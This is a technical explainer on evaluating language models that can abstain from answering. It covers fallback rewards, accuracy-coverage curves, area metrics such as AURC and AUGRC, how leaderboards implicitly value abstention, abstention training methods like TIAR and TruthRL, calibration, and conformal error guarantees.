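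With the fixed penalty, the score is highest at 60% abstention, where it is 0.744, compared with 0.740 at 30%. Abstaining on the 0.70 group raises S by 0.107, while the penalty for those 30 extra abstentions is 0.103. But the true J falls to 0.68, no better than answering everything.

Measuring the fee again doesn't solve the problem. At 60% abstention, the fee S − r is 0.45, and maximising S − 0.45α leads back to 30% abstention. The fee there is 0.343, so the engineer would switch between the two policies forever.

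The error doesn't depend on the example's large groups. Suppose q falls smoothly and the system is at its best policy, with coverage c and q = r. Declining a few more questions removes answers with accuracy r from a set with average accuracy S, which raises S by (S − r)/c per unit of abstention. The fixed penalty for abstaining is S − r, which is smaller than this gain whenever coverage is below 1 and S is above r. So a system that already abstains the right amount will appear to gain from abstaining more. Davidov and colleagues avoid this in their own method by keeping r fixed and letting S − r change.

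### When the fallback reward exceeds selective accuracy

If r is greater than S, the "abstention penalty" is negative and J is below r, so the system would earn more by declining every question. For example, GPT-5-mini was right on 43% of the SimpleQA questions it attempted. If r is 0.5, its J is 0.160 + 0.632 × 0.5 = 0.476, compared with 0.5 for never answering.

Declining everything may still not be the best policy. In the four-group example with r = 0.8, answering every question earns 0.68 and declining every question earns 0.80, but answering only the 40 easiest earns 0.86. An S below r means the system is giving some answers it should withhold. It can do better than declining everything if and only if its confidence scores can pick out a group of answers with accuracy above r.

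This failure is easier to spot on scales where abstaining earns 0. With the payoffs in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, the average score is coverage × (S − τ), so a negative score means the system does worse than if it never answered. On the scale with payoffs of 1, 0 and r, a J of 0.476 can look respectable, and readers have to compare it with r to see the failure.

### An abstention reward that depends on the question

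The reward for abstaining can also differ between questions, for example because the human expert knows some subjects better than others. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the version of Chow's rule for this case. Each item x has its own rejection cost d(x), and the system rejects the item if its most probable class has a probability of at most 1 − d(x).

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, also vary the reward by question, but their change leaves the threshold at 0.5. They start from the reward used by Wei and colleagues, which is 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. They object that its threshold ignores how difficult each question is. Their new reward for abstaining is the expected loss it avoids, 1 − p, minus the expected gain it gives up, p, which comes to 1 − 2p.

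Under these payoffs, answering earns 2p − 1 on average and abstaining earns 1 − 2p, so abstaining is better when p is below 0.5, as before. The conversion table gives the same result. With a = 1 − 2p, the threshold is (1 + a)/2 = 1 − p, and p is greater than 1 − p only when it is above 0.5.

The new reward doubles the strength of the incentive but leaves the threshold at p = 0.5. Abstaining beats answering by 1 − 2p when its reward is 0, and by 2 − 4p under the new reward. At p = 0.2, the advantage of abstaining rises from 0.6 to 1.2, and at p = 0.7, the advantage of answering rises from 0.4 to 0.8. The derivation in effect counts the same comparison twice, since 1 − 2p is already the amount by which abstaining beats answering when abstaining earns 0. The original reward also takes difficulty into account, because the better choice depends on whether each question's own p is above or below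 0.5. Pan and colleagues describe earlier work by Wu and colleagues that sets the abstention reward to 2t − 1, where t is a risk level chosen by the user. That reward does move the threshold, to t.

A stronger incentive could still help a model learn. Pan and colleagues train with GRPO, which samples several responses to each question, eight in their case. It calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the response. Pan and colleagues estimate p for each question as the share of attempted answers that are correct.

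Putting 1 − 2p directly into the rewards can weaken the encouragement for a rare success on a hard question. Suppose one of the eight responses is correct, three are wrong and four abstain. The estimate of p is 0.25, so the abstention reward rises from 0 to 0.5. This raises the group's average from −0.25 to 0 and increases the standard deviation, so the correct answer's advantage falls from about 1.9 to 1.3. When Pan and colleagues tried this version, average accuracy was 0.76 percentage points lower than with the original reward, while abstention F1 was 0.15 higher. Abstention F1 combines the share of abstentions that were warranted with the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained.

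TIAR therefore calculates the advantages with the original rewards and then adds 1 − 2p to those of the abstentions only. In the group of eight, each abstention's advantage rises from about 0.4 to 0.9 and the others stay the same. TIAR still favors abstaining when p is below 0.5 and answering when p is above it. But the estimate of p can be very rough. If seven responses abstain and the eighth is correct, the estimate is 1, and TIAR lowers the advantage of all seven abstentions by 1.

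Pan and colleagues tested TIAR on AbstentionBench, a collection of 31 datasets and subsets with questions that a model should decline for reasons such as missing information or a false premise. With Llama 3.1 8B, TIAR had a higher abstention F1 than the original reward on 17 of the 31. A fair coin would give 17 or more heads in 31 tosses about 36% of the time. TIAR had higher accuracy on 11 of the 24 datasets where accuracy was measured, and its average accuracy was 72.6%, against 72.7% for the original reward.

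The paper also reports that TIAR had the best abstention F1 in five of six categories, each represented by one dataset. This holds only if ties count and the results for two base models are combined. TIAR was best or tied for best in two categories with Llama and in three others with Qwen3-8B.

Each result comes from a single training run, and the runs seem to vary a lot. When Pan and colleagues multiplied the adjustment by 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 1, accuracy on one dataset of time-sensitive questions was 54%, 37%, 56% and 55%. They suggest that a small adjustment destabilises training without providing enough signal. Chance differences between runs could explain the drop at 0.3 just as well, and differences of that size would hide any benefit from doubling the incentive.

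## Estimating and comparing frontiers

In the examples so far, each question came with a known probability of a correct answer. Someone testing a real system has only a list of answers, each with a confidence score and a mark of right or wrong.

To estimate the curve, the evaluator needs test questions that are new to both the model and whatever produces the confidence scores. The model must answer every question, and someone grades the answers. The evaluator then sorts the answers from most to least confident and moves a threshold down the list, recording coverage and selective accuracy for the answers at or above it.

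Suppose ten answers score 0.97, 0.94, 0.90, 0.88, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.61, 0.45 and 0.30. The answers at 0.90, 0.61 and 0.30 are wrong, and so is one of the three at 0.80.

| Threshold | Coverage | Correct answers released | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 10% | 1 | 100% |
| 0.94 | 20% | 2 | 100% |
| 0.90 | 30% | 2 | 66.7% |
| 0.88 | 40% | 3 | 75% |
| 0.80 | 70% | 5 | 71.4% |
| 0.61 | 80% | 5 | 62.5% |
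| 0.45 | 90% | 6 | 66.7% |
| 0.30 | 100% | 6 | 60% |

If the system's scores were the true probabilities that its answers are correct, and the number of questions were unlimited, selective accuracy would never rise as coverage grew. Here it rises twice, because the list is short and perhaps also because the scores rank the answers imperfectly.

The score doesn't have to be a probability. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) check scientific claims by splitting each one into conditions and comparing every condition with the evidence. Their confidence score is the largest gap between support and contradiction for any critical condition. Sweeping a threshold over this score still traces a curve, even though the score isn't the probability of being right.

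Evaluations should grade the answer that a user would receive. To measure what a model is capable of, Yang and colleagues counted a mathematics question as solvable if any of five attempts was correct. A question with a 30% chance of success on each attempt would count as solvable 83% of the time. Using these labels to plot a curve for single answers would considerably overstate the model's accuracy.

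A curve measured this way describes one model with one confidence score. Apart from sampling error, the frontier lies on or above the curve, and a better confidence score for the same model may produce higher points.

### Ties and small samples

The three answers at 0.80 enter together, so no threshold in the table gives a coverage of 50% or 60%. Sorting software will still put them in some order. At 60% coverage, selective accuracy is 83% if the two correct ones come first and 67% if the wrong one is among the first two. A random order gives 72% on average. Zhang and colleagues choose at random among tied answers to fill the last places at a cut-off, which avoids rewarding a system for the order of answers in a file.

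At low coverage, the estimate of selective accuracy rests on few answers. With n answers released, its standard error is about √(S(1 − S)/n).

On a test of 1,000 questions, a measured selective accuracy of 84.3% at 70% coverage has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. At 5% coverage the system answers only 50 questions, and if 95% of those answers are correct, the standard error is 3.1 points. Reducing that to 1 point would take a test of 9,500 questions. At 1% coverage, all ten answers may well be correct, and the usual formula then gives a standard error of zero, even though a system whose true selective accuracy was 74% would get all ten right about 5% of the time.

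The expected reward J is much steadier at low coverage because it counts every question, including the declined ones. At 5% coverage and r = 0.5, its standard error on the same 1,000 questions is about 0.003.

A bootstrap shows how much the curve might change with a different sample of questions. The evaluator draws questions at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, until the sample is as large as the test set, and then recomputes the curve. After several hundred repetitions, the middle 95% of the values at a given coverage form a 95% interval. To compare two systems, the evaluator should use the same sampled questions for both and take the difference between their curves each time, since a sample of harder questions tends to lower both curves.

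Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, used 500 such draws to compare confidence scores for image classifiers. They also averaged over several training runs, usually five. Redrawing questions doesn't show how much a second training run would differ from the first. It also doesn't help much where the sample contains no errors. If the 50 most confident answers are all correct, most redraws will show 100% accuracy there too.

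One test set is enough to report a whole curve, but an evaluator who uses the curve to choose a threshold should report that threshold's accuracy on a separate set of graded answers. If someone tries many settings on the test set and keeps the one that looks best, the choice depends partly on luck. Suppose 20 unrelated confidence scores each release 100 answers, all with a true accuracy of 90%. The standard error is 3 points, so the best of the 20 will typically appear to be about 95% accurate. Neighbouring thresholds on one score share most of their answers, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Abdaljalil and colleagues were stricter about the cut-offs for deciding whether evidence supports or contradicts a condition, and fixed them once for all models and datasets to avoid fitting them to a benchmark.

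### Areas under the curve

Researchers often reduce a curve to one number, most commonly the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). This is the average selective risk over all coverages, so lower is better. With N answers ranked from most to least confident, it is the average of the error rates among the first answer, the first two, and so on up to all N. The four-group system has an AURC of 0.125.

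This average gives confident errors a very large weight. An error in the most confident answer counts in all N error rates, and it raises the earliest ones most because they cover only a few answers. Traub and colleagues propose an alternative, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), which averages the wrong answers released as a share of all questions, including those the system doesn't answer. The table shows how much a single wrong answer among 100 adds to each measure.

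| Position of the wrong answer | Added to AURC | Added to AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.0519 | 0.0100 |
| 50th | 0.0071 | 0.0051 |
| 100th | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Moving the error from 50th place to 1st multiplies its effect on AURC by seven and roughly doubles its effect on AUGRC.

As a result, a system can have a better AURC than another despite being worse at both answering and ranking. Suppose two systems each give ten answers. The first gets its most and least confident answers wrong, while the second gets its fourth, fifth and sixth most confident answers wrong. The standard measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one.

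| Wrong answers | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 10th | 80% | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.11 |
| 4th, 5th and 6th | 70% | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.18 |

The second row has the better AURC despite its lower accuracy and AUROC. Traub and colleagues treat this as a flaw, which it is for a general measure of quality. But a user with r above 0.83 might disagree, because the system in the second row earns more at that level. Its first three answers are all correct, and such a user wants few others.

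Traub and colleagues found a case on the CIFAR-10 images where one combination of network and confidence score was better than another at both classifying and ranking, but had a worse AURC. The better combination made 446 errors, and just four of them caused the early peaks in its risk curve, at coverages up to about 27%. Most of the confident errors were on ambiguous or wrongly labelled images, so AURC was partly measuring mistakes in the labels.

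When 13 confidence scores were ranked by each measure on six datasets, the top three differed between measures on five of the six. The rankings were stable across bootstrap draws, so the choice of measure does change which score looks best. Which ranking a user should prefer depends on the coverage at which they will run the system.

Excess AURC, or E-AURC, is a system's AURC minus the AURC that a perfect ranking of the same answers would have. If a share e of the answers is wrong, a perfect ranking includes no wrong answers until coverage reaches 1 − e, and its AURC is e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e). For the four-group system, the perfect ranking's AURC is 0.058 and the E-AURC is 0.067.

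E-AURC still depends somewhat on accuracy, although the subtraction is meant to leave only the quality of the ranking. If the scores are random, AURC equals e. A system that is 90% accurate then has an E-AURC of 0.095, and one that is 70% accurate has 0.250, even though neither ranks its answers better than chance.

AUGRC separates the two influences more cleanly. Traub and colleagues derive the formula

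AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

where a is the accuracy with no abstentions. Improving either accuracy or AUROC always lowers AUGRC. They describe the value as the chance that, of two answers drawn at random, both are wrong or the wrong one has the higher score. By their formula it is half that chance. The four-group system has an AUGRC of 0.085, so the chance is 17%.

AUGRC can also mislead. Accuracy alone accounts for 0.051 of the four-group system's AUGRC of 0.085, so a modest gain in accuracy can offset a worse ranking. Like AURC, it also gives equal weight to every coverage from 0 to 100%, including those at which nobody would run the system. Traub and colleagues mention averaging over only the relevant part of the curve as a possible remedy.

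### The fallback reward hidden in a single score

Papers on abstention training usually report one operating point per model and summarise it in a single score. Zhang and colleagues point out that any such score must assign some value to an abstention. Accuracy over all questions gives it the same value as a wrong answer, so r = 0. The hallucination rate, here the share of all questions answered wrongly, gives it the same value as a correct answer, so r = 1. Accuracy minus the hallucination rate values it halfway between the two, so r = 0.5 and the score equals 2J − 1.

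Their example uses the two models from the discussion of gaps in the curve. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and the other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The table also includes a system that never answers.

| Score | Implied r | Answers 5% | Answers 80% | Never answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 | 4.95% | 72% | 0% |
| Accuracy minus hallucination rate | 0.5 | 4.9 points | 64 points | 0 points |
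| 1 minus hallucination rate | 1 | 99.95% | 92% | 100% |

In the last row, the system that never answers ranks first. Withholding a random half of a model's answers would also halve its hallucination rate without improving any of its decisions. Selective accuracy, which ignores abstentions, would be higher for the model that answers 5% of questions, at 99% compared with 90%.

Current leaderboards show the same disagreement. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from the AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, has 3,000 questions, according to *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the firm's account of its methods. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so its r is 0.5. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon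 has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, because otherwise its net score would have put it in the top three.

These figures give two operating points. With 68% correct and a net score of 46, Claude Fable 5.1 got 22% of the questions wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and declined or partly answered over a third. If partial answers earn the same as abstentions, Claude Fable 5.1 has the higher J when r is below about 0.35, and Gemini 4 Carbon does when r is above that. A firm whose staff would have to research every declined question from scratch might sensibly pick Claude Fable 5.1, even though it ranks third.

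Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that aren't correct, including partial answers and abstentions. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, its hallucination rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%. If it then correctly answers ten of the questions it had declined, the rate rises to 10 out of 30, or 33%. On this measure alone, a model that has made any errors scores better by declining a question than by answering it correctly, so the implied r is above 1.

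A very small model can therefore have a low hallucination rate. On the previous version of the leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%, while GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score, 44.

Artificial Analysis (2026) also includes the test in its general index of model ability, where accuracy has a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate has 5%. The combination has no fixed r. If G is a model's accuracy and h its hallucination rate, one more answer raises the combined score only if its chance of being correct is above 1/(3 − 2G − h). This threshold is 0.65 for the model with 60 right, 10 wrong and 30 declined, and 0.53 for a model with 30 right, 35 wrong and 35 declined. The more accurate model has to be surer of an answer before answering improves its score, which is hard to justify if both serve the same users.

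In the first results from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%. Their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%, so Grok 4 got about 39% of all questions wrong and GPT-5 about 49%, giving net scores of around 0 and −10. Only three frontier models scored above 0, so at r = 0.5 nearly all the models would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

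Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead on the net score at that time to few hallucinations, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI to accuracy. On the current version, an Anthropic model leads on accuracy, and its hallucination rate works out to about 69%. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable, because the October 2026 revision removed questions that were too easy for models, but Anthropic's change still shows that a developer's place on the frontier can move a long way in a year.

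### When two curves cross

Crossings like the one between Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon also occur when both systems use the best policy for each r. Suppose system B has a 0.85 chance of being correct on 70 of 100 questions and a 0.40 chance on the other 30. If it answers everything, it is right 71.5% of the time, compared with 68% for the four-group system, but it has no group of very safe answers. The table gives the best J for each system.

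| Fallback reward r | Four-group system | System B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.680 | 0.715 | 0.035 |
| 0.2 | 0.690 | 0.715 | 0.025 |
| 0.4 | 0.710 | 0.715 | 0.005 |
| 0.6 | 0.770 | 0.775 | 0.005 |
| 0.7 | 0.800 | 0.805 | 0.005 |
| 0.8 | 0.860 | 0.835 | −0.025 |
| 0.85 | 0.890 | 0.850 | −0.040 |
| 0.9 | 0.920 | 0.900 | −0.020 |
| 0.95 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0 |

For both systems, J rises piecewise linearly with r. Between r = 0.40 and r = 0.70, the two lines are parallel because both systems answer 70 questions, and B's is slightly higher because it gets 59.5 of them right instead of 59. Above 0.70, the four-group system gives only its 40 safest answers, so its J becomes 0.38 + 0.6r, while B's is still 0.595 + 0.3r. The two are equal at r = 0.717. B is better below that value, and the four-group system is better from there up to 0.95, above which both should decline everything.

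The four-group system does better than B on both area measures, with an AURC of 0.125 against 0.173 and an AUGRC of 0.085 against 0.095. Its advantage comes from coverages below 67%, where its selective accuracy is higher. The area measures don't show that a user with r = 0.5 would run either system at 70% coverage and get a slightly higher average reward from B.

Averaging J over r has the same weakness unless the range is sensible. Over r from 0 to 1, B averages 0.777 and the four-group system averages 0.771. Over r from 0.5 to 0.9, the four-group system leads by 0.815 to 0.807. People can at least debate which range to use, since r has a meaning outside the test. A hospital can say roughly how much a referral is worth compared with a correct answer, but it would struggle to justify weighting coverages of 10% and 90% equally.

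An evaluation should report J at several values of r across the range that users might plausibly have, along with the coverage and selective accuracy at each value, so that readers can look up the results for their own r. If one system has the higher J over the whole range, users don't need to agree on an exact r. If the lines cross, the better system for each user depends on which side of the crossing their r falls. Each system's thresholds should be chosen on data separate from the test data, so that neither system benefits from thresholds that happen to suit the test data.

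The differences also need confidence intervals. With 1,000 questions and independent results for the two systems, the standard error of the difference in J at r = 0.5 is about 0.015, three times B's lead. At r = 0.85, the four-group system leads by 0.04, with a standard error of about 0.01. Such a test would not distinguish the systems around r = 0.5, but it would support recommending the four-group system at r = 0.85.

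### Matched coverage

Zhang and colleagues compare the curve of a post-hoc system with the single operating point of a model trained to abstain. They adjust the post-hoc system's threshold until it answers as many test questions as the trained model, then compare the selective risk of the two. At equal coverage, the system with lower risk has the higher J at every r, so the comparison at that point doesn't require choosing r. The matching uses the confidence scores but not the grades, so doing it on the test questions doesn't bias the result the way choosing the threshold with the best test results would.

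They also split the risk into two parts. Compared with a starting model that answers everything, a system can have fewer errors because it corrects some answers or because it withholds some wrong ones. If R₀ is the starting model's error rate and c is coverage, then

selective risk = R₀/c − A − D × (1 − c)/c

A, the answering ability, is the number of wrong answers the system has corrected minus the number of correct answers it has made wrong, divided by the number of questions it answers. D, the distinguishing ability or rejection precision, is the share of declined questions that the starting model would have got wrong. The equation is exact because it only counts what happened to each answer. In the four-group example at 70% coverage, R₀ is 0.32, A is 0, and 21 of the 30 declined questions would have been wrong, so D is 0.70. The risk is 0.457 − 0.300 = 0.157, as before.

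Zhang and colleagues applied this to TruthRL, the training method of Wei and colleagues, with its standard reward of 0 for abstaining. They used three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of short factual questions, which the models answered from memory. On average, TruthRL had lower risk than post-hoc selection applied to the same starting models.

The starting models' rejection precision depended heavily on the confidence score. It averaged 59.5% when the score was the mean log-probability of the answer's tokens (the word pieces a model generates) and 74.8% when the model judged whether its own answer was true. It reached 84.6% with semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, here across ten extra answers to each question. TruthRL's rejection precision was 84.3%, so its remaining advantage was in answering ability, which it improved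 by 5.1 points on average.

In one of the nine pairings of model and dataset, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with TruthRL on questions from TriviaQA, answered 72.7% of them with a risk of 16.2%. The untrained model with semantic entropy had a risk of 22.1% at the same coverage, 5.9 points higher. TruthRL's better answers lowered its risk by 6.1 points, and its slightly worse rejections raised it by 0.2 points.

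However, methods with equal average rejection precision can still have different risks, because the formula multiplies D by (1 − c)/c. At 20% coverage, each additional point of precision lowers risk by four points. Qwen3-8B was near that coverage on PopQA, a set of questions about popular and obscure entities, where semantic entropy's precision was only one point higher than TruthRL's. As a result, the untrained model had a risk of 28.5%, compared with 31.5% for TruthRL, even though training had improved the answers.

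D also scores each abstention by what the starting model would have answered. After training, TruthRL might have been able to answer some of the questions it declined, but the decomposition would still count those abstentions as good rejections if the starting model got the questions wrong. The decomposition is arithmetically exact, but it doesn't fully measure how well a trained model's abstentions match the questions it would get wrong.

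If abstention training helps mainly by improving the answers, then ordinary training for accuracy should help as much. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training each starting model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, and using a separate confidence score to decide when to abstain. Their best confidence score overall came from a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether an answer is correct, which they fitted to each trained model using graded answers. They call the combination of accuracy training and the probe TAPS. They compared it with three versions of TruthRL that used different rewards for abstaining, with R-Tuning, which teaches a model from examples to say whether it is sure, and with UCPO, a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts the value of abstaining during training.

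| Abstention training method | Its mean risk | Mean risk of TAPS with a probe at the same coverage |
|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward 0.5 | 28.1% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward 0 | 26.9% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward −0.5 | 27.3% | 25.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 22.6% |

TAPS clearly did better than R-Tuning and UCPO, which both had higher mean risk than even the untrained models with semantic entropy. Compared with TruthRL, TAPS with a probe had a mean risk 1.5 points lower and won 17 of 27 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent coin flips, TAPS would win at least 17 of them 12% of the time, but they aren't independent, since each accuracy-trained model appears in three of them. The whole advantage comes from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, where TAPS won all nine comparisons, by 5.1 points on average. On the other two models, it won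 8 of 18 and its mean risk was 0.3 points higher. The evidence therefore supports treating TAPS as about equal to TruthRL, and possibly better for reasoning models. Even if it only matches TruthRL, TAPS is useful because its coverage stays adjustable.

The evidence for accuracy training itself is stronger. It lowered risk under post-hoc selection in 81 of 90 matched comparisons, by 3.6 points on average. It often made the model's own confidence signals worse at ranking answers, especially for Llama 3.1 8B, but the better answers usually made up for this. AURC improved in 28 of 36 cases. The probe's ranking held up best, probably because Zhang and colleagues refitted it after training.

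Grading adds some uncertainty because the answers were graded by another language model, which agreed with human graders on 91% of a sample of 300. Nearly all its mistakes were correct answers marked wrong, so the true risks are probably lower than the reported ones. It made this mistake on 8 of 100 outputs from TruthRL and 9 of 100 from the accuracy-trained models. These rates are close enough that the comparison looks fair, but samples of 100 are too small to rule out a difference of a point or two, which is about the size of the average gap.

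Comparing models at matched coverage also tests a trained model at only one coverage level. To see more of the curve, Zhang and colleagues used a probe to score confidence in the answers of TruthRL's Qwen3-8B models and withheld the least confident ones. This can lower coverage but can't raise it, because the probe has no answers to score for questions the model declined. On TriviaQA, the resulting curve largely overlapped with that of TAPS. On PopQA and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, TruthRL with a probe was sometimes better at low coverage, and TAPS was better near TruthRL's original coverage. These curves cross too, so a user who wants only a few very safe answers might still gain from abstention training. Zhang and colleagues leave larger models, questions with retrieved documents and tasks that take several steps to future work.

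## Setting the threshold when confidence is only estimated

Rabanser and Papernot showed that rescaling confidence scores without changing their order leaves the accuracy-coverage curve unchanged. But a user with r = 0.8 still needs to know which score corresponds to an 80% chance of being correct, and that depends on calibration.

Suppose an overconfident model scores the four groups at 0.98, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.30, when the true probabilities are 0.95, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.10. The scores still rank the groups correctly, so the curve is unchanged. But at r = 0.8 the system now answers the second group, because its score of 0.85 is above the threshold. Those 30 answers earn 0.70 each on average, while abstaining would have earned 0.80, so J falls from 0.86 to 0.83. Raising the threshold on the score to 0.9 would restore J to 0.86 without changing any score.

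The other three scores are also too high, but they cause no harm at r = 0.8. At r = 0.5, the harmful score would be the 0.60 given to the 0.40 group.

### Calibrating a filter and learning a better one

Terven and colleagues measured both effects in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. They had the open model Qwen3-14B answer 2,000 TriviaQA questions from memory. They then asked the same model whether each answer was true, and a filter used the relative probabilities of "True" and "False" as a confidence score. On the paper's payoff scale, described earlier, the average score is J − r, so never answering scores 0. The table averages the results for thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

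| Method | Coverage | Selective risk | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw filter | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.075 |
| Calibrated filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 |
| Learned selector, calibrated | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | undefined | 0 |

To calibrate the filter, Terven and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to 500 graded answers. The curve changes the scores but not their order, so AUROC stayed at 0.779. The whole improvement from −0.075 to +0.024 came from a better cutoff point in the same ranking.

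Calibration couldn't make the score more informative, though. At a threshold of 0.85, the calibrated filter released only 2 of the 2,000 answers. Nearly all its coverage came at the 0.65 threshold, where it released 40.2% of the answers, and 23.0% of those were wrong.

The learned selector ranks the answers differently. Terven and colleagues trained a version of the same model to judge answers, using 8,000 graded answers to 2,000 other questions. Its AUROC was 0.852. At a threshold of 0.65, it released about as many answers as the filter, but only 16.2% of them were wrong. At 0.85, it still released 20.9% of the answers, and 11.3% of those were wrong.

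The selector's average score was 0.018 higher than the calibrated filter's, with a 99% interval from 0.010 to 0.026, and it scored higher in all three training runs. Using the same 8,000 labels to rescale the old score with logistic regression brought no improvement, so the benefit came from the new ranking. The paper's experiment with training the answering model by reinforcement learning was inconclusive.

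Terven and colleagues also tested both methods on 500 questions from NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions without supporting documents, keeping the calibration from TriviaQA. The selector scored −0.012 and the calibrated filter −0.031, so both did worse than never answering. At the 0.65 threshold, only 54% of the selector's released answers were correct, although it had given each one a more than 65% chance of being correct. Its AUROC was still 0.787, so the change of questions hurt its ranking less than its calibration. Grading some NQ-Open answers might have been enough to correct the threshold, but Terven and colleagues didn't test this.

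An answer counted as correct only if it matched a listed reference after minor normalisation. A review of 150 responses found 40 correct answers that this matching had marked wrong. The responses were not a simple random sample, so this doesn't give an overall error rate. ChatGPT proposed the corrected labels and one person checked them. With these labels, the selector's lead on TriviaQA stayed at 0.018. Its NQ-Open score rose to −0.004, with a 95% interval from −0.015 to 0.006, so it is unclear whether the selector does better there than abstaining on every question. The same strict matching supplied the calibration labels, so the estimated probabilities were probably too low and the systems may have abstained more than they should.

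### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A threshold calibrated on a sample can be off by chance. If 5% of the released answers in a sample are wrong, the true rate at that threshold could easily be 7%. A user who needs a firm limit on the error rate has to leave a margin for sampling error.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method calculates this margin from the binomial distribution. For each threshold it tries, it counts the released sample answers and the errors among them. It then finds the true error rate at which the probability of seeing so few errors is only a small value, δ. With δ = 5%, that rate is 6.2% for 2 errors in 100 answers and 2.9% for 20 errors in 1,000, although the observed rate is 2% in both cases.

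Each extra threshold is another chance to be misled by the sample, so the method divides δ by the number of thresholds it tries, which is 13 for a sample of 5,000. The guarantee holds for any confidence score, as long as the sample and the future questions are drawn independently from the same source, but a poor score reduces coverage or leaves the bound above the target. *Learn then Test* (2021) uses the same binomial calculation but treats the choice of threshold as a series of statistical tests.

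Conformal abstention limits a different quantity, the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, take n graded questions and choose the lowest threshold at which

(wrong answers released + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ the limit

With 199 graded questions and a limit of 5%, the threshold may let through at most 9 wrong answers. The calculation adds 1 to this count in case the next question also produces an error, which gives 10 out of 200, or 5%. The chance of a wrong answer to the next question is then at most 5% if the graded questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. This chance is an average over all the samples the user might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can still give a threshold that is too low. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues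 also tested stricter versions that hold with high probability for the sample in hand.

One test of the method used Google's Gemini Pro on 4,000 puzzles about when a person could have visited a place. The confidence score estimated how many of ten extra responses agreed with the model's answer. With the error rate limited to 10% and the threshold set on 3,200 graded questions, the system answered 8.2% of the test questions wrongly and declined 11.7%. When the score was the log-probability of the answer, the error rate was about the same, but the system declined 21.9% because that score was worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

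### Errors among answers and errors among questions

In the four-group example, a system that answers the easiest 70 questions makes 11 errors on average, which is 15.7% of its answers but 11% of all questions. The gap grows as coverage falls. A system that answers 10 questions out of 100 and gets 5 of them wrong meets a 5% limit on errors among all questions, even though half its answers are wrong. A person deciding whether to trust an answer needs a limit on the share of answers that are wrong.

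That limit is harder to guarantee because raising the threshold can increase the share of released answers that are wrong, even though it never increases their number. In the earlier list of ten answers, raising the threshold from 0.88 to 0.90 lowered selective accuracy from 75% to 66.7%. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that Geifman and El-Yaniv's binary search can therefore fail to find a threshold that meets the target.

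*LEC* (2025) proposed a less cautious rule for errors among answers, which takes the most permissive threshold at which the number of errors in the sample, plus one, is no more than the permitted share of released answers. Wang, Ye and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on *LEC*, gave an exact counterexample in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026). With 25 graded examples and a limit of 20%, the rule's true error rate is 20.8%, so the rule doesn't guarantee the limit.

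Their replacement starts from a threshold shown to be safe on separate graded data, then relaxes it by a limited number of examples. On TriviaQA with a 20% error limit, the better of its two versions released between 0.4% and 39% of the answers from four Qwen models. The *LEC* rule released between 35% and 64%, with observed error rates within 0.3 percentage points of the limit. The replacement therefore gave up much of the coverage to guard against a failure that didn't occur in these tests.

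Wang and colleagues also report that two versions of *Learn then Test* released more answers than their own method in 51 of 60 comparisons. Its guarantee holds with high probability for the particular threshold chosen, whereas theirs holds only on average over the samples used to choose the threshold. On this evidence, *Learn then Test*, the older method, looks like the better default.

None of these guarantees holds separately for each kind of question, as *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) stresses. A system that answers 90 general questions with a 3% error rate and 10 medical questions with a 23% error rate still meets an overall limit of 5%.

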